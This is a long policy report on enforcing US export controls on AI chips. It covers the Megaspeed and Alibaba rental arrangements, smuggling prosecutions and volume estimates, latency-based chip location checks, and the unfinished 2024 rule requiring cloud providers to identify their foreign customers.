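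Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says Alice Huang left in August 2025. It has hired an American law firm for a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Alibaba says Apex never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions. Nvidia says it follows the government's lists of prohibited customers and is cooperating with congressional investigations.

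The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia chips, was helping Chinese companies evade export controls. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that the chips were diverted.

### What each party could see

Nvidia sells most of its chips through server makers, but it had some direct knowledge of Megaspeed, which advertised itself as an Nvidia cloud partner and whose data centers Nvidia checked. Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory* relays a Bloomberg report that Megaspeed had imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia saw on those checks. The missing chips could have been in storage, in buildings Nvidia did not visit, or in China, and Nvidia could not tell which by counting the chips it saw.

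Nvidia's other checks had a similar limit. It asked two server makers, Supermicro and Dell, to audit customers in Southeast Asia, according to a report relayed by Fortune (2025). The auditors were to check that customers still had their servers, which would not show who was using them.

As the server maker, Aivres knew what Megaspeed ordered and what it paid. The order for 249 GB300 modules dates from July 2025, a month after Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed. Either the order was never filled or Nvidia's decision did not bind a company further down the supply chain. Nvidia now says it is completing its due diligence on Aivres and does not plan to sell to it.

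The landlords had less information. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, rented space and power and brought its own servers. YTL knew how much electricity its tenant wanted and required a $300 million bank guarantee, so it had examined the tenant's ability to pay. But it had no obvious commercial reason to ask about the tenant's customers.

Only Megaspeed had a record of its approvals, which list the customer, the quantity of equipment, the price and often the dates and location. But they also include about $300 million in cloud-services agreements between its Singapore and Malaysian subsidiaries. If Speedmatrix had reported its customers to a registry, it could have truthfully entered "Megaspeed International, Singapore" and left out Apex. A registry would therefore need to trace each rental through companies in the same group.

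Corporate records cited in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) show that Speedmatrix pledged IT and network equipment to Apex in June 2024 as security for its contractual obligations. Apex, which was both lender and customer, therefore had an interest in the equipment as well as a contract for computing capacity. Malaysian corporate records still listed the arrangement in November 2026, so anyone who searched them could find part of the link between Megaspeed and Alibaba.

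Chinese lenders used a more detailed register. China's central bank keeps a credit registry of equipment that companies have pledged or otherwise used to obtain financing. Reuters found up to $270 million of AI servers and modules there, listed by companies connected to Alice Huang's family and business associates, according to China Money Network's *China AI Financing Records Link $270 Million in Servers* (2026). One entry covers 128 servers in Shanghai with eight processors each and a total of 989 petaflops. This gives

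989,000 trillion operations per second ÷ 1,024 chips ≈ 966 trillion per chip,

close to the H100's speed on 16-bit numbers. The documents do not show that these were barred chips, or when and how they entered China. Nvidia could legally sell the H800, a chip of about the same speed, to Chinese customers until late 2023. Still, a database designed for lenders held the location, number and approximate speed of the chips, most of what a chip register would need.

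Malaysia's government had little reason to keep such a record. Malaysia requires no permit to import AI chips, though it has required one to re-export American chips since July 2025, according to *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (Tan Ai Leng, 2026). Officials visited data centers that Speedmatrix occupied, but the trade ministry says the visits were routine and did not clear the company. In June 2025, the ministry said that data centers were "free to make their own commercial decisions" (Fortune, 2025).

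The servers in Singapore's investigation passed through on their way to Malaysia without entering the local market, so Singapore had mostly paperwork to examine. The police could not rely on companies' declarations alone to establish whether the servers had moved on from Malaysia. They needed records from the countries where the servers started and ended up, and asked the United States for help. They also wanted information from Supermicro, which gave limited cooperation. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says repeated requests to US authorities since July 2025 have produced limited information or assistance about the company.

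BIS used its power to demand sales records from Nvidia. It also visited Megaspeed in Singapore on June 24, 2025, but that check was voluntary, and the servers that the Singapore police were trying to trace had gone to Malaysia. Singapore learned of the American interest in Megaspeed only on the day of the visit, four months into its own investigation. The Commerce Department had been investigating since the previous year. Access to a common record would have helped both investigations, but so would direct communication between the two governments.

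### Which rentals were lawful

Apex signed these contracts while US rules still generally let a provider rent out lawfully bought chips, even to a company that would have needed a license to buy them. The rentals themselves were therefore probably lawful, although AsiaOne reports only that earlier rules did not "fully" cover such arrangements.

Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025) describes two possibilities that US investigators are looking into. Megaspeed might have shipped chips to China without a license, or it might be a Chinese company in practice despite its Singapore registration. If its headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, suppliers needed a license to sell it advanced chips from November 2023 onward, even if every chip stayed in Malaysia and every customer was Malaysian.

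The financing raises a third possibility, that Megaspeed was buying for Alibaba and not for its own rental business. US rules introduced in 2023 were meant to curb shipments of restricted chips acquired on behalf of Chinese firms. Prosecutors could argue that Megaspeed acquired the chips this way if Apex in effect paid for the racks and held security over them. Megaspeed could answer that cloud companies often ask large customers to pay in advance. The deposits were large enough to make this a serious question, but their size does not prove that Megaspeed was buying for Alibaba.

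Better records would help investigators determine where the chips went, who controlled Megaspeed and whom it bought them for. But even with perfect records of the ordinary rentals, officials would have had no general prohibition to enforce.

The US government also knew the gap existed. The administration withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 and took 18 months to produce the replacement it had promised. In the meantime, the Commerce Department shelved draft rules, including one to restrict chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand. Parekh argues that a loophole two administrations left open is "a policy choice, not a crime". This argument is persuasive about renting, but it does not excuse a false declaration or an unlicensed shipment.

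### The August 2026 mapping exercise

BIS began to survey the rental market in August 2026. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that BIS enforcement staff were compiling one list of countries with black markets that moved restricted chips into China and another of countries where Chinese companies used the chips remotely, which was legal at the time.

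In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model whose benchmark scores came close to those of the newest American models. A senior White House official then alleged that Moonshot had acquired Nvidia's top chips illegally and was also using them remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. The official had not coordinated the accusation with the Commerce Department, and BIS's enforcement staff began their review a few days later.

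The accusation combined illegal conduct with conduct that might have been legal. Moonshot might have broken no US export rule if it rented from a Thai provider that had bought its chips lawfully, but buying chips for Moonshot without a required license could have been an offense. A registry of users could have shown officials whether Moonshot was renting in Thailand, from whom and how much. They would still have needed purchase records to determine how the provider got the chips.

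BIS had to collect these facts afterwards because no one had a general duty to report them. Export officials normally learn about a transaction from a license application or a customs filing, but renting out compute produced neither. The agency was still trying to establish which countries were involved, a much less specific question than which companies were using which chips.

But BIS had been investigating Megaspeed for about two years by then and had asked for Nvidia's sales records more than a year earlier. It could have surveyed the market sooner. Its doubtful authority over cloud services may have discouraged it, since an agency has less reason to count transactions it may have no power to stop.

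### Would a registry have changed the outcome?

If Nvidia had been able to look up Megaspeed in a registry of compute users in March 2025, a good entry would have listed Apex as a customer, Alibaba as its ultimate parent, several hundred Blackwell systems and an agreement running to March 2028. The export rules would not have required Nvidia to stop selling to Megaspeed because of that information alone. Nvidia's policy was to follow the government's lists of prohibited customers, and Apex was not on the Entity List until November 2026.

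The registry could have mattered before the law changed, partly because Nvidia had its own limit on its cloud partners' Chinese business, which ranged from 30% to 49% according to Parekh. Apex dominates the customer entries in Megaspeed's records, so if the limit applied to Megaspeed at the time, Nvidia could have seen a likely breach. Nvidia would then have had to decide whether to enforce its terms against a customer spending billions of dollars.

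Megaspeed showed warning signs that could be seen without a registry. It had emerged from a Chinese gaming company, and its assets had grown about ninetyfold in a year. It imported equipment worth thousands of times its cash on hand without explaining where the money came from, according to Thairath Online. Under BIS's guidance, sellers should look into circumstances like these. A supplier might not have had all of this information before the first sale, but it could have asked for accounts and an explanation of the funding before later sales.

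Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, a month after investigators asked for records and with no new database in place. This is the best evidence about Nvidia's motive, and it suggests that official attention changed the company's incentives, though Nvidia may also have learned something from searching those records. Either way, the government's request led Nvidia to stop selling, which ordinary customer checks had not done.

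A registry would probably not have stopped the Apex rentals, because the sellers had no general legal duty to refuse them and would have lost a lot of money by doing so. It might have exposed the gap in the chip count earlier if someone had compared the imports with the capacity Megaspeed reported renting out. It would have done less to identify who controlled Megaspeed, unless the registry's staff had investigated the owners instead of accepting the filings.

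Under the November rule, the operator of the 249 racks needs a license to keep running them if they are running for Apex. BIS would have to judge what the capacity was for, but Megaspeed's internal contracts name only Apex as the customer, not the users of the machines.

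## Smuggled servers and chips that report their location

Smuggling leaves fewer records than renting. A provider in Malaysia has accounts for its tenants, but once a server has entered China illegally, there may be no company outside the country that knows who runs it. On December 8, 2026, US prosecutors unsealed an indictment alleging that an executive working on Megaspeed's behalf conspired to divert servers to China, according to PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026).

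Two older cases give more detail about the paperwork. One is an American case that prosecutors call Operation Gatekeeper. The other is a Singaporean case about servers that local companies bought from American and Taiwanese manufacturers.

### Operation Gatekeeper

Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips in about eight months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for the chips.

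The $160 million is roughly the value of the chips Hsu agreed to buy, but much less reached China. Prosecutors valued the chips that did at about $50 million, according to Covering Katy, a local news site. The Wire China reports that the original agreement was for more than 7,000 chips. Based on the plea deal, the research group Epoch AI counts 1,776 that arrived, in *Diversion and resale* (2026).

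The seller was Lenovo, which has headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina. Hsu first bought 60 baseboards, circuit boards that each connect up to eight chips, for $10.8 million. He told Lenovo's compliance staff that the end user was in the United States, but the buyer was a company in Shenzhen. For a later order worth $55.6 million, he named an AI company in Thailand, while Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company, paid the deposit. Court documents do not indicate that Lenovo took part in the scheme, and Lenovo says Hsu falsified his identity and paperwork.

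Fortune Global wired Hsu $1.5 million, and two days later he paid Lenovo the same amount. As with ALX Solutions, the payments pointed to the real buyer, but Lenovo could see only the one from Hsu.

The customs records were also unreliable. *Criminal Complaint*, by BIS special agent Fox (2025), describes two months of export filings by a New York shipping company. The filings listed the goods as adapters that needed no license, gave an air freight facility near Toronto as the final destination and left the classification code blank. The address of the company named as the exporter was a co-working space, and agents could find no valid bank account or business activity for the company. But blank codes are probably too common among ordinary goods for BIS to investigate each one.

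BIS intercepted one of Hsu's shipments in Atlanta in February 2025. In May it received a tip about a warehouse in New Jersey, where agents then detained about $30.3 million of equipment. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling, told The Wire China that the person who gave the tip had acted "out of the goodness of their heart".

Prosecutors have also charged two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, who pleaded not guilty. Their trial was due to start on June 15, 2026, but the judge postponed it without setting a new date, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026). On the day the Justice Department announced the case, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers in China. The judge ordered prosecutors to hand over White House communications about that policy, then withdrew the order, according to Bloomberg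 Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026).

### The Singapore case

Singapore charged three men in February 2025 with lying to server suppliers about who would use the equipment. Prosecutors told a court the following month that the transactions came to $390 million, according to Reuters' *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves $390 million of transactions* (2025).

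The case has since grown to four people and four companies, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026). Three of the people were key officers of the Aperia Group, which allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that one of its own companies would be the end user. The fourth, Li Ming, allegedly told Super Micro that his company, Luxuriate Your Life, would keep its servers and lease them to others. Police have frozen a house worth about 55 million Singapore dollars and seized about 1 million Singapore dollars from bank accounts.

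These charges are for fraud and related offenses, not export control violations, so prosecutors need to show that the buyers lied but not that the servers reached China. Singapore's home affairs minister said only that the servers may contain Nvidia chips, according to The Star's *One more individual with AI chip fraud charged* (2026).

The table combines the two cases. Apart from the facts that Hsu admitted, its entries are allegations.

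| Record | Who relied on it | What was false or missing |
|---|---|---|
| End user | Server sellers | Hsu named American and Thai users; Aperia named itself |
| Buyer's business | Super Micro | Li Ming described a leasing company |
| Description of the goods | Warehouses, carriers, customs | Generic parts instead of AI chips |
| Classification code | US customs and BIS | Blank |
| Final destination | US customs and BIS | A freight facility in Canada |
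| Exporter | US customs and BIS | A company with no business that agents could find |
| Contents of pallets | A US logistics company | Orders gave only number, weight and size |

Most of these records began as statements by the buyer or its agents, which the next company copied or could not check. A registry that collected the same statements would have contained the same errors.

The leasing claim is an exception. A company that really leased out millions of dollars' worth of servers would have customers and a data center. If providers had to report both to a registry, Super Micro could have asked why Luxuriate Your Life had no entries, at least before a repeat order, since a new company would have a good excuse for having none.

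### Estimates of how many chips reached China

Court cases give a partial and rather uneven count. In *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, Dennis (2026) counts eleven people charged and about $974 million across four US cases filed since November 2025. That total includes the full $160 million from Hao Global. More than half comes from a case against three people accused of selling $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers to a company in Southeast Asia. Dennis includes only the $510 million that prosecutors trace to China, although prosecutors allege that most of the servers went there.

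Researchers have tried to estimate how much chip smuggling went undetected. They usually convert different chips into "H100-equivalents", based on how many 8-bit operations each chip performs per second.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
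| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The first figure comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a CNAS working paper. They multiplied the number of dealers selling smuggled chips in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* projected their result through 2025.

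Epoch AI made two estimates and combined them. One also multiplies the number of dealers by sales per dealer, using 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 and about 200 to 12,000 chips per dealer. After adjusting for chips that bypass dealers, this estimate is about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

The other estimate starts from chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, make up 89% of that. The Megaspeed figure is the gap between the 136,000 chips it imported and the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia found. Epoch AI adjusts for the chance that some of the missing chips did not go to China, then scales up for undetected smuggling. It assumes that between 10% and 80% of diversion is detected, with 25% as the middle value. The resulting estimate is about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

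The three estimates in the table all draw on the same count of dealers, so they don't independently support one another. Trade statistics provide a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Some of the gap may have causes other than smuggling. For example, the two countries may record goods that pass through a third port differently.

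Large-scale smuggling seems well established, but the total could be several times higher or lower than the central estimates. Epoch AI's central estimate would be about a third of all China's AI compute, and it excludes chips that Chinese companies use remotely.

### What BIS can check for itself

BIS had a budget of $191 million in fiscal year 2025, which Congress raised to about $235 million for 2026. The 2025 budget, which paid for writing rules and processing licenses as well as enforcement, was less than two-fifths of the $510 million in the Supermicro case. According to CNAS, BIS's enforcement budget has fallen in real terms, even though its duties grew sharply in 2022. The Wire China describes a steady loss of staff since the start of 2025.

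The bureau posts about a dozen export control officers abroad. They and visiting agents carry out a little over a thousand end-use checks a year, which have to cover every kind of controlled product, from machine tools to aircraft parts. Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 H100-equivalents is about 3% of the world's stock, so the total is around 22 million.

Much of that stock is in the United States, and one visit to a large data center can cover thousands of chips, so the comparison is less damning than it looks. A more serious problem is that inspectors see only what is in the building that day, and smugglers have deceived them even about that. In testimony to a House committee in 2025, Gregory Allen cited a report that before one inspection, smugglers had relabeled other machines with the serial numbers of servers already in China.

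The United States has also asked other governments to help. In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister said Washington wanted his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, according to Fortune.

### How a chip can prove where it is

Location verification would let officials check chips without visiting them. It relies on a secret key inside each chip and on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A check has four steps:

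1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip uses its secret key to sign the number and sends back the result.
3. The landmark stops the timer and checks the signature against the manufacturer's record of that chip's matching public key.
4. The landmark calculates the greatest distance the signal could have traveled in that time.

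The random number prevents anyone from preparing an answer in advance. The signature identifies the chip, so another chip could not pass for it with a copied serial number or a false label.

Light travels about 300 kilometers per millisecond. Because the signal has to go out and back,

maximum distance = 300 × reply time ÷ 2.

Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and a chip that should be in southern Malaysia answers in 2 milliseconds. The chip is then within 300 kilometers, which rules out all of China. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometers away, so a chip there would need at least

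2 × 2,600 ÷ 300 ≈ 17 milliseconds.

In practice it would need at least 26, because light moves about a third more slowly in optical fiber.

Slow replies are less informative. If a congested network delays the Malaysian chip's answer to 25 milliseconds, the maximum distance is 3,750 kilometers, which no longer rules out Hong Kong. The time the chip spends signing also widens the circle. Landmarks can repeat the test and use the fastest reply, since network problems can only add delay. For the same reason, a virtual private network can't make a distant chip look closer.

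The method can therefore often establish which part of the world a chip is in, but not which building. It works best when the chip is near a landmark and far from a border. For example, a 300-kilometer circle around Hanoi includes part of China.

Location reporting also depends on the key staying secret, because anyone who extracted it could respond from somewhere else. The chip also has to be switched on and connected, so the boxed chips in the New Jersey warehouse couldn't have responded. A chip that stops responding might be broken, in storage or in China, so someone has to decide how long to wait before investigating.

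If the chips in the Singapore case had supported location checks, and Dell and Super Micro had required regular replies, the two suppliers could have noticed when servers left the area or stopped replying. They would still have needed a chip register to know where each chip belonged.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of the House introduced a companion bill. As introduced, it would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on controlled AI chips before export. License holders would also have to tell BIS if they had credible information that a chip had moved, gone to a different user or been tampered with.

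The last duty covers more than location, but a license holder can only report what it learns. Lenovo had no location data to contradict Hsu and no way to see who was using the chips. The bill's location requirement would have given it only the location data.

Nvidia said in December 2025 that it was developing optional monitoring software for data center operators that would estimate where their chips were. Like the method above, it would use the delay in communication with Nvidia's servers. Honest operators could use the software to reassure their suppliers, but smugglers would not install it unless sellers made it a condition of supply. Sellers reportedly did this with the ban on Chinese customers in November 2026.

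An Nvidia spokesperson told The Wire China that building data centers from smuggled chips is "a nonstarter, both technically and economically", partly because Nvidia does not support or repair restricted products. Lennart Heim, an AI policy analyst, agrees that schemes the size of Hsu's can't supply the clusters needed to develop frontier models, but thinks they could serve research institutions or military users running smaller simulations.

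### A known chip with an unknown user

A successful check proves that a particular chip, or at least its key, was within a certain distance of a landmark at a certain time. It doesn't show who owns the chip, who controls the data center or who is logged in. The 2,300 Blackwell chips that INF Tech was reportedly using in Indonesia could all have passed, because they were where they were supposed to be.

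The November 2026 rule depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, but a chip's reply time does not change when a Chinese company takes over the lease from an Indonesian one.

Location checks could still help test what providers report about their customers. If 1,000 chips responded from a data center whose operator had listed users for only 600, officials could ask about the other 400, which might be idle or used by a customer the operator had left out. The comparison would not reveal a false name if the operator had listed users for all 1,000 chips.

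## The 2024 plan to make cloud companies identify foreign customers

A chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it, but the company renting it out has at least an account name and a payment record. Between 2021 and 2024, the US government worked on a rule that would have made American cloud companies check who was using those accounts. The rule would have covered almost every kind of rented computing, from a single web server to a cluster of AI chips. The Commerce Department published a full draft in January 2024 but does not appear to have issued a final version.

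### From hackers to AI models

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which addressed hacking, on January 19, 2021, his last full day in office. Foreign attackers were renting American servers, using them against American targets and moving to new ones before investigators could catch up. Some rented through foreign resellers that might not record who their customers were.

The order applied to "infrastructure as a service" (IaaS), the rental of processing power, storage or networks on which customers run their own software. Under the order, the Commerce Department had to propose rules requiring American IaaS providers to verify their foreign customers and keep records on them. According to the law firm Steptoe, the order also provided for "special measures", which are restrictions on countries or people found to be using American cloud services for attacks.

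SC Media's *Last-minute Trump order adds new security regulation to cloud providers* compared the plan to banks' customer checks and reported a 180-day deadline, which the Commerce Department missed. The department first asked for public comments in September 2021, received 21, and took more than two more years to write a draft.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 30, 2023, added a requirement to report foreigners who used American cloud services to train large AI models with potential uses in cyberattacks. It also called for foreign resellers of those services to verify their own customers.

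### The Egan and Heim proposal

The same month, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed customer checks designed for AI from the start. The checks were intended partly to close the gap in export controls that let Chinese companies rent chips they could not buy.

They opposed a complete ban on Chinese customers because providers can cut off a rental at any time, unlike an exported chip, which nobody can recall, and because a ban might push customers toward non-American suppliers. They wanted providers to identify their largest customers and BIS to require a license before a provider supplied large amounts of compute to a company on the Entity List.

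Their threshold was the total number of operations a customer performed, set initially at about the level used to train GPT-4. They cited an estimate that training GPT-4 had cost $50 million, so few customers would have reached it. A provider could calculate the total from its bills. At full speed on 16-bit numbers, one H100 performs

989.4 trillion × 3,600 seconds ≈ 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations per hour.

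Renting 1,000 H100s for 30 days provides 720,000 chip-hours, or at most about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Renting 300 H100s for 100 days provides the same total. The November 2026 rule treats these rentals differently because it measures the capacity a customer rents at one time. A Chinese customer renting 1,000 H100s would exceed the rule's threshold of about 760, but one renting 300 would not, however long the rental lasted.

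Measuring total use catches slow training runs, but the provider may not know the total until the customer has used the compute. Egan and Heim suggested warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. They expected few surprises, since a customer that wants thousands of chips usually has to negotiate with a sales team first.

Banking rules provided a model and some warnings. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Some customers responded by splitting transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold. Supervision is also expensive. The 2024 federal budget plan included $229 million for FinCEN, the Treasury unit that enforces the banking rules, more than BIS's entire 2025 budget.

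### What the draft rule required

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) was much broader than the Egan and Heim proposal. It set no minimum size for customer checks and covered even free trial accounts. Each provider would have written its own "customer identification program" with at least the following parts.

| Part | What the provider would do | Who would hold the information |
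|---|---|---|
| Customer data | Collect name, address, place of incorporation, payment source, email, phone number, and network addresses with the time of each access | Provider |
| Beneficial owners | Identify people who own at least 25% of the customer or have "substantial control" over it | Provider |
| Verification | Use documents or other methods to form a reasonable belief about who the customer is | Provider |
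| Failed verification | Decide when to refuse, restrict, monitor or close an account | Provider, with figures going to Commerce |
| Record keeping | Keep records for two years after the account closes or was last used | Provider |
| Foreign resellers | Require them to run a similar program, and drop those that don't fix failures | Reseller, with a description of the program going to the provider and Commerce |
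| Annual certification | Describe the program, count customers and list foreign resellers | Commerce |
| AI training report | Identify the foreign customer and describe the training run | Commerce |

Providers would have had to determine which customers were foreign and then verify them. They could have chosen their own methods, as long as these suited their size and risks. This flexibility would have helped small companies, but two providers could have reached different conclusions about the same customer.

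The draft's ownership rules were better suited to identifying hackers than corporations. They defined a beneficial owner as a natural person, whereas export controls on AI chips depend on the ultimate parent company. For example, Alibaba is the parent of Apex, a customer of Megaspeed. If no individual held 25% of Apex through Alibaba, a provider could have met the requirement by listing the executives who controlled Apex, without naming Alibaba.

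A Chinese group could also have rented computing power through a subsidiary incorporated in Delaware, which the draft would have treated as American. The provider would have had to verify the subsidiary only if the subsidiary had a foreign beneficial owner. That could have depended on whether someone abroad had "substantial control" over it, and Commerce was still seeking comments on that term.

Resellers would have remained a weak point. An American provider would have had to certify each foreign reseller's customer-identification program every year and give Commerce a copy within ten days of a request. But the reseller would generally have kept the customer records, so the provider could have certified the program without knowing who the customers were. Commerce could not estimate how many foreign resellers existed, because only the providers had that information.

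The maximum civil penalty for a violation would have been the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. Willful violations could have led to a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison.

### The report on AI training

The AI training report came closest to an entry in a registry of compute users. A provider would have had to file one within 15 days of a transaction that could result in a foreign person training a covered model, or within 15 days of learning about such a transaction. The report would have listed the customer, its beneficial owners, the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, and the main type of AI chip, and described how the customer protected its model from theft.

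Commerce would have learned who was using the compute, how much they were using and for how long. On the form, cloud companies would have reported where the customer's request came from, but not specifically where the chips were.

Providers would have reported only training, so a customer that rented thousands of chips to run a finished model would not have appeared in the reports. The duty to report also depended on the provider's "knowledge", defined as in export controls. Commerce left how large a model had to be to be covered to later guidance, so nobody could tell how many reports to expect. Many reports might have concerned British or Japanese companies, since the duty applied to foreigners of every nationality.

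### What a provider can see without reading customer data

A compute provider needs to know which type of chip a customer used and for how many hours in order to prepare a bill. According to Egan and Heim, customers also generally specify in their orders the kind of cluster they want and how its chips are connected. The provider can see payments and login addresses and measure how much data enters and leaves its network. Egan and Heim list large data flows to or from a country of concern as a possible warning sign.

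None of this reliably shows what the chips are doing, because training a model and running one can both use a lot of compute. Contracts often prevent providers from looking at a customer's work, and some services make it technically impossible. In "confidential computing", the hardware protects data from the provider even while processing it.

Egan and Heim suggested studying whether providers could use network traffic patterns to distinguish training a large model from serving users. Chips used for training usually have to exchange results constantly, while chips used to answer users' questions can work in smaller groups. But some training methods have a model generate huge numbers of answers and learn from their scores, which can look much like serving users.

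A bill does not show whether the work is commercial or military, or whether it would qualify for the November 2026 rule's recommender exemption. Egan and Heim wanted providers to ask customers about their purpose and follow up if their usage didn't match the answer. That could expose a customer that claimed to run a small chatbot and ordered a giant training cluster, but not one with a plausible cover story.

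They also mentioned "proof of training", a way for customers to show how they had used their compute without revealing their data. It was an idea for further research, and providers could not buy it.

### Disputes over cost, privacy and effectiveness

Commerce estimated that checking a customer and recording the result would take an average of 20 minutes. It estimated that the whole rule would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year, with one-time costs spread over ten years. The range was so wide largely because Commerce did not know how many companies resold cloud services. It counted 25 core providers for the low estimate and added all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers for the high one, although it thought most of them probably did not resell cloud services.

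The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents cloud providers, web hosts and similar companies, argued that even this was far too low. It cited a survey in which banks put the cost of a customer review at $500 to $4,500, compared with $39 in Commerce's estimate. The banks took 31 to 210 days to complete a review.

The comparison probably exaggerates the cost of checking an ordinary cloud customer, because the survey came from Fenergo, which sells software for such reviews, and because banks also have to assess risks and monitor customers for suspicious activity. But 20 minutes seems too short to check a company with owners in several countries.

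Cost was a strong objection to a rule that covered free trials, but it matters much less for the largest AI customers, the ones that concern export officials. Even a $4,500 review would have been negligible next to Apex's billion-dollar deposits with Megaspeed.

The coalition also objected on privacy grounds. It argued that providers could not know who was foreign without checking everyone, and that a broad reading of the rule would cover blogging platforms and cloud storage, so that ordinary people would in effect need "a license to use the Internet". Commerce's draft did not require providers to verify Americans, and it required them to restrict access to the records. But providers would still have had to collect personal data from Americans to establish that they were American.

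Critics also doubted that the checks would work. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called them ineffective at reducing abuse on a large scale and asked the government to revise or rescind the 2021 order. The coalition quoted a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications security, which concluded in 2023 that such checks were unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign attackers and could cause friction with allies.

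That conclusion was about hackers, who can do a lot of damage from one cheap server rented under a stolen name. A company training a large model needs thousands of chips for weeks and usually has to negotiate a contract. Such a company would find it harder to hide its identity, but Hsu's orders from Lenovo showed that it can be done.

Some commenters warned in 2021 that foreign customers would leave American providers if the government imposed special measures, so the draft required Commerce to consider the competitive harm before imposing them. The coalition also questioned whether the emergency powers law behind the rule let Commerce regulate dealings between Americans or the transmission of information.

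BIS said the draft incorporated many of the 2021 comments. Commerce had dropped the idea of collecting national identification numbers, offered exemptions to providers with good security programs, and left out the foreign subsidiaries of American providers. Agencies normally answer comments when they publish the final rule, but Commerce never published one, so the 2024 critics never got a full reply.

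### What became of the draft

Commerce stopped taking comments on April 29, 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Closed consultation on rule to implement the AI Executive Order*. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on January 20, 2025, which removed the instructions behind both the AI training reports and the duties of foreign resellers. The basic requirement to identify foreign customers came from Trump's 2021 order, so the revocation did not by itself end that part of the plan.

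Congress was still considering the Cloud Security Act and the Remote Access Security Act in 2026, which also suggests that the draft never became binding. The due diligence now in force comes from the November 2026 rule, which BIS based on its control over chips, not on either executive order.

### Why separate records would not have made a registry

If Commerce had finished the rule, customer records would have been spread across dozens or perhaps hundreds of companies. This can work for hacking investigations, because investigators often start with the network address of an attacking server. They use the address to find the provider, whose records may identify the customer.

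Export investigators often start with a company's name and need to find out who is renting chips to it. BIS was in this position when a White House official accused Moonshot AI of using restricted chips remotely. Under the 2024 draft, it might have had to ask every provider and reseller. The AI training reports would have helped only if Moonshot had trained a large enough model on an American provider's service and the provider had known about it.

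Each provider would have seen only what customers rented from it. Egan and Heim expected some customers to split large projects among providers, much as bank customers split their transactions, and suggested that providers share information to catch them. American competition law may restrict such sharing between rivals, but Egan and Heim saw a hopeful precedent in a government statement that properly designed sharing of information about cybersecurity threats was unlikely to raise competition concerns.

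They also pointed to private set intersection, a cryptographic method for finding the entries that two lists share. In a simple version, two providers each scramble their customers' identifiers with a secret key, exchange the results, and scramble each other's list again. The order of scrambling makes no difference, so a customer on both lists gets the same code on each. The providers can then identify the customers they share without revealing the names of the rest.

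But this works only if both providers recorded the same identifier. The draft did not require a company registration number, and a name can be spelled several ways. A customer that used a different subsidiary with each provider would produce no match.

The draft encouraged some cooperation: a provider that joined a consortium for privacy-preserving data sharing would have had a better chance of an exemption from the customer identification rules. But the consortium was meant to detect cyberattacks and wasn't tasked with adding up each customer's compute.

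The draft would have left out many foreign providers. It covered American companies and foreign companies that resold their services, but expressly did not count an American provider's foreign subsidiary as an American provider. It would therefore not have covered Megaspeed's business with Apex, even though the servers contained American chips.

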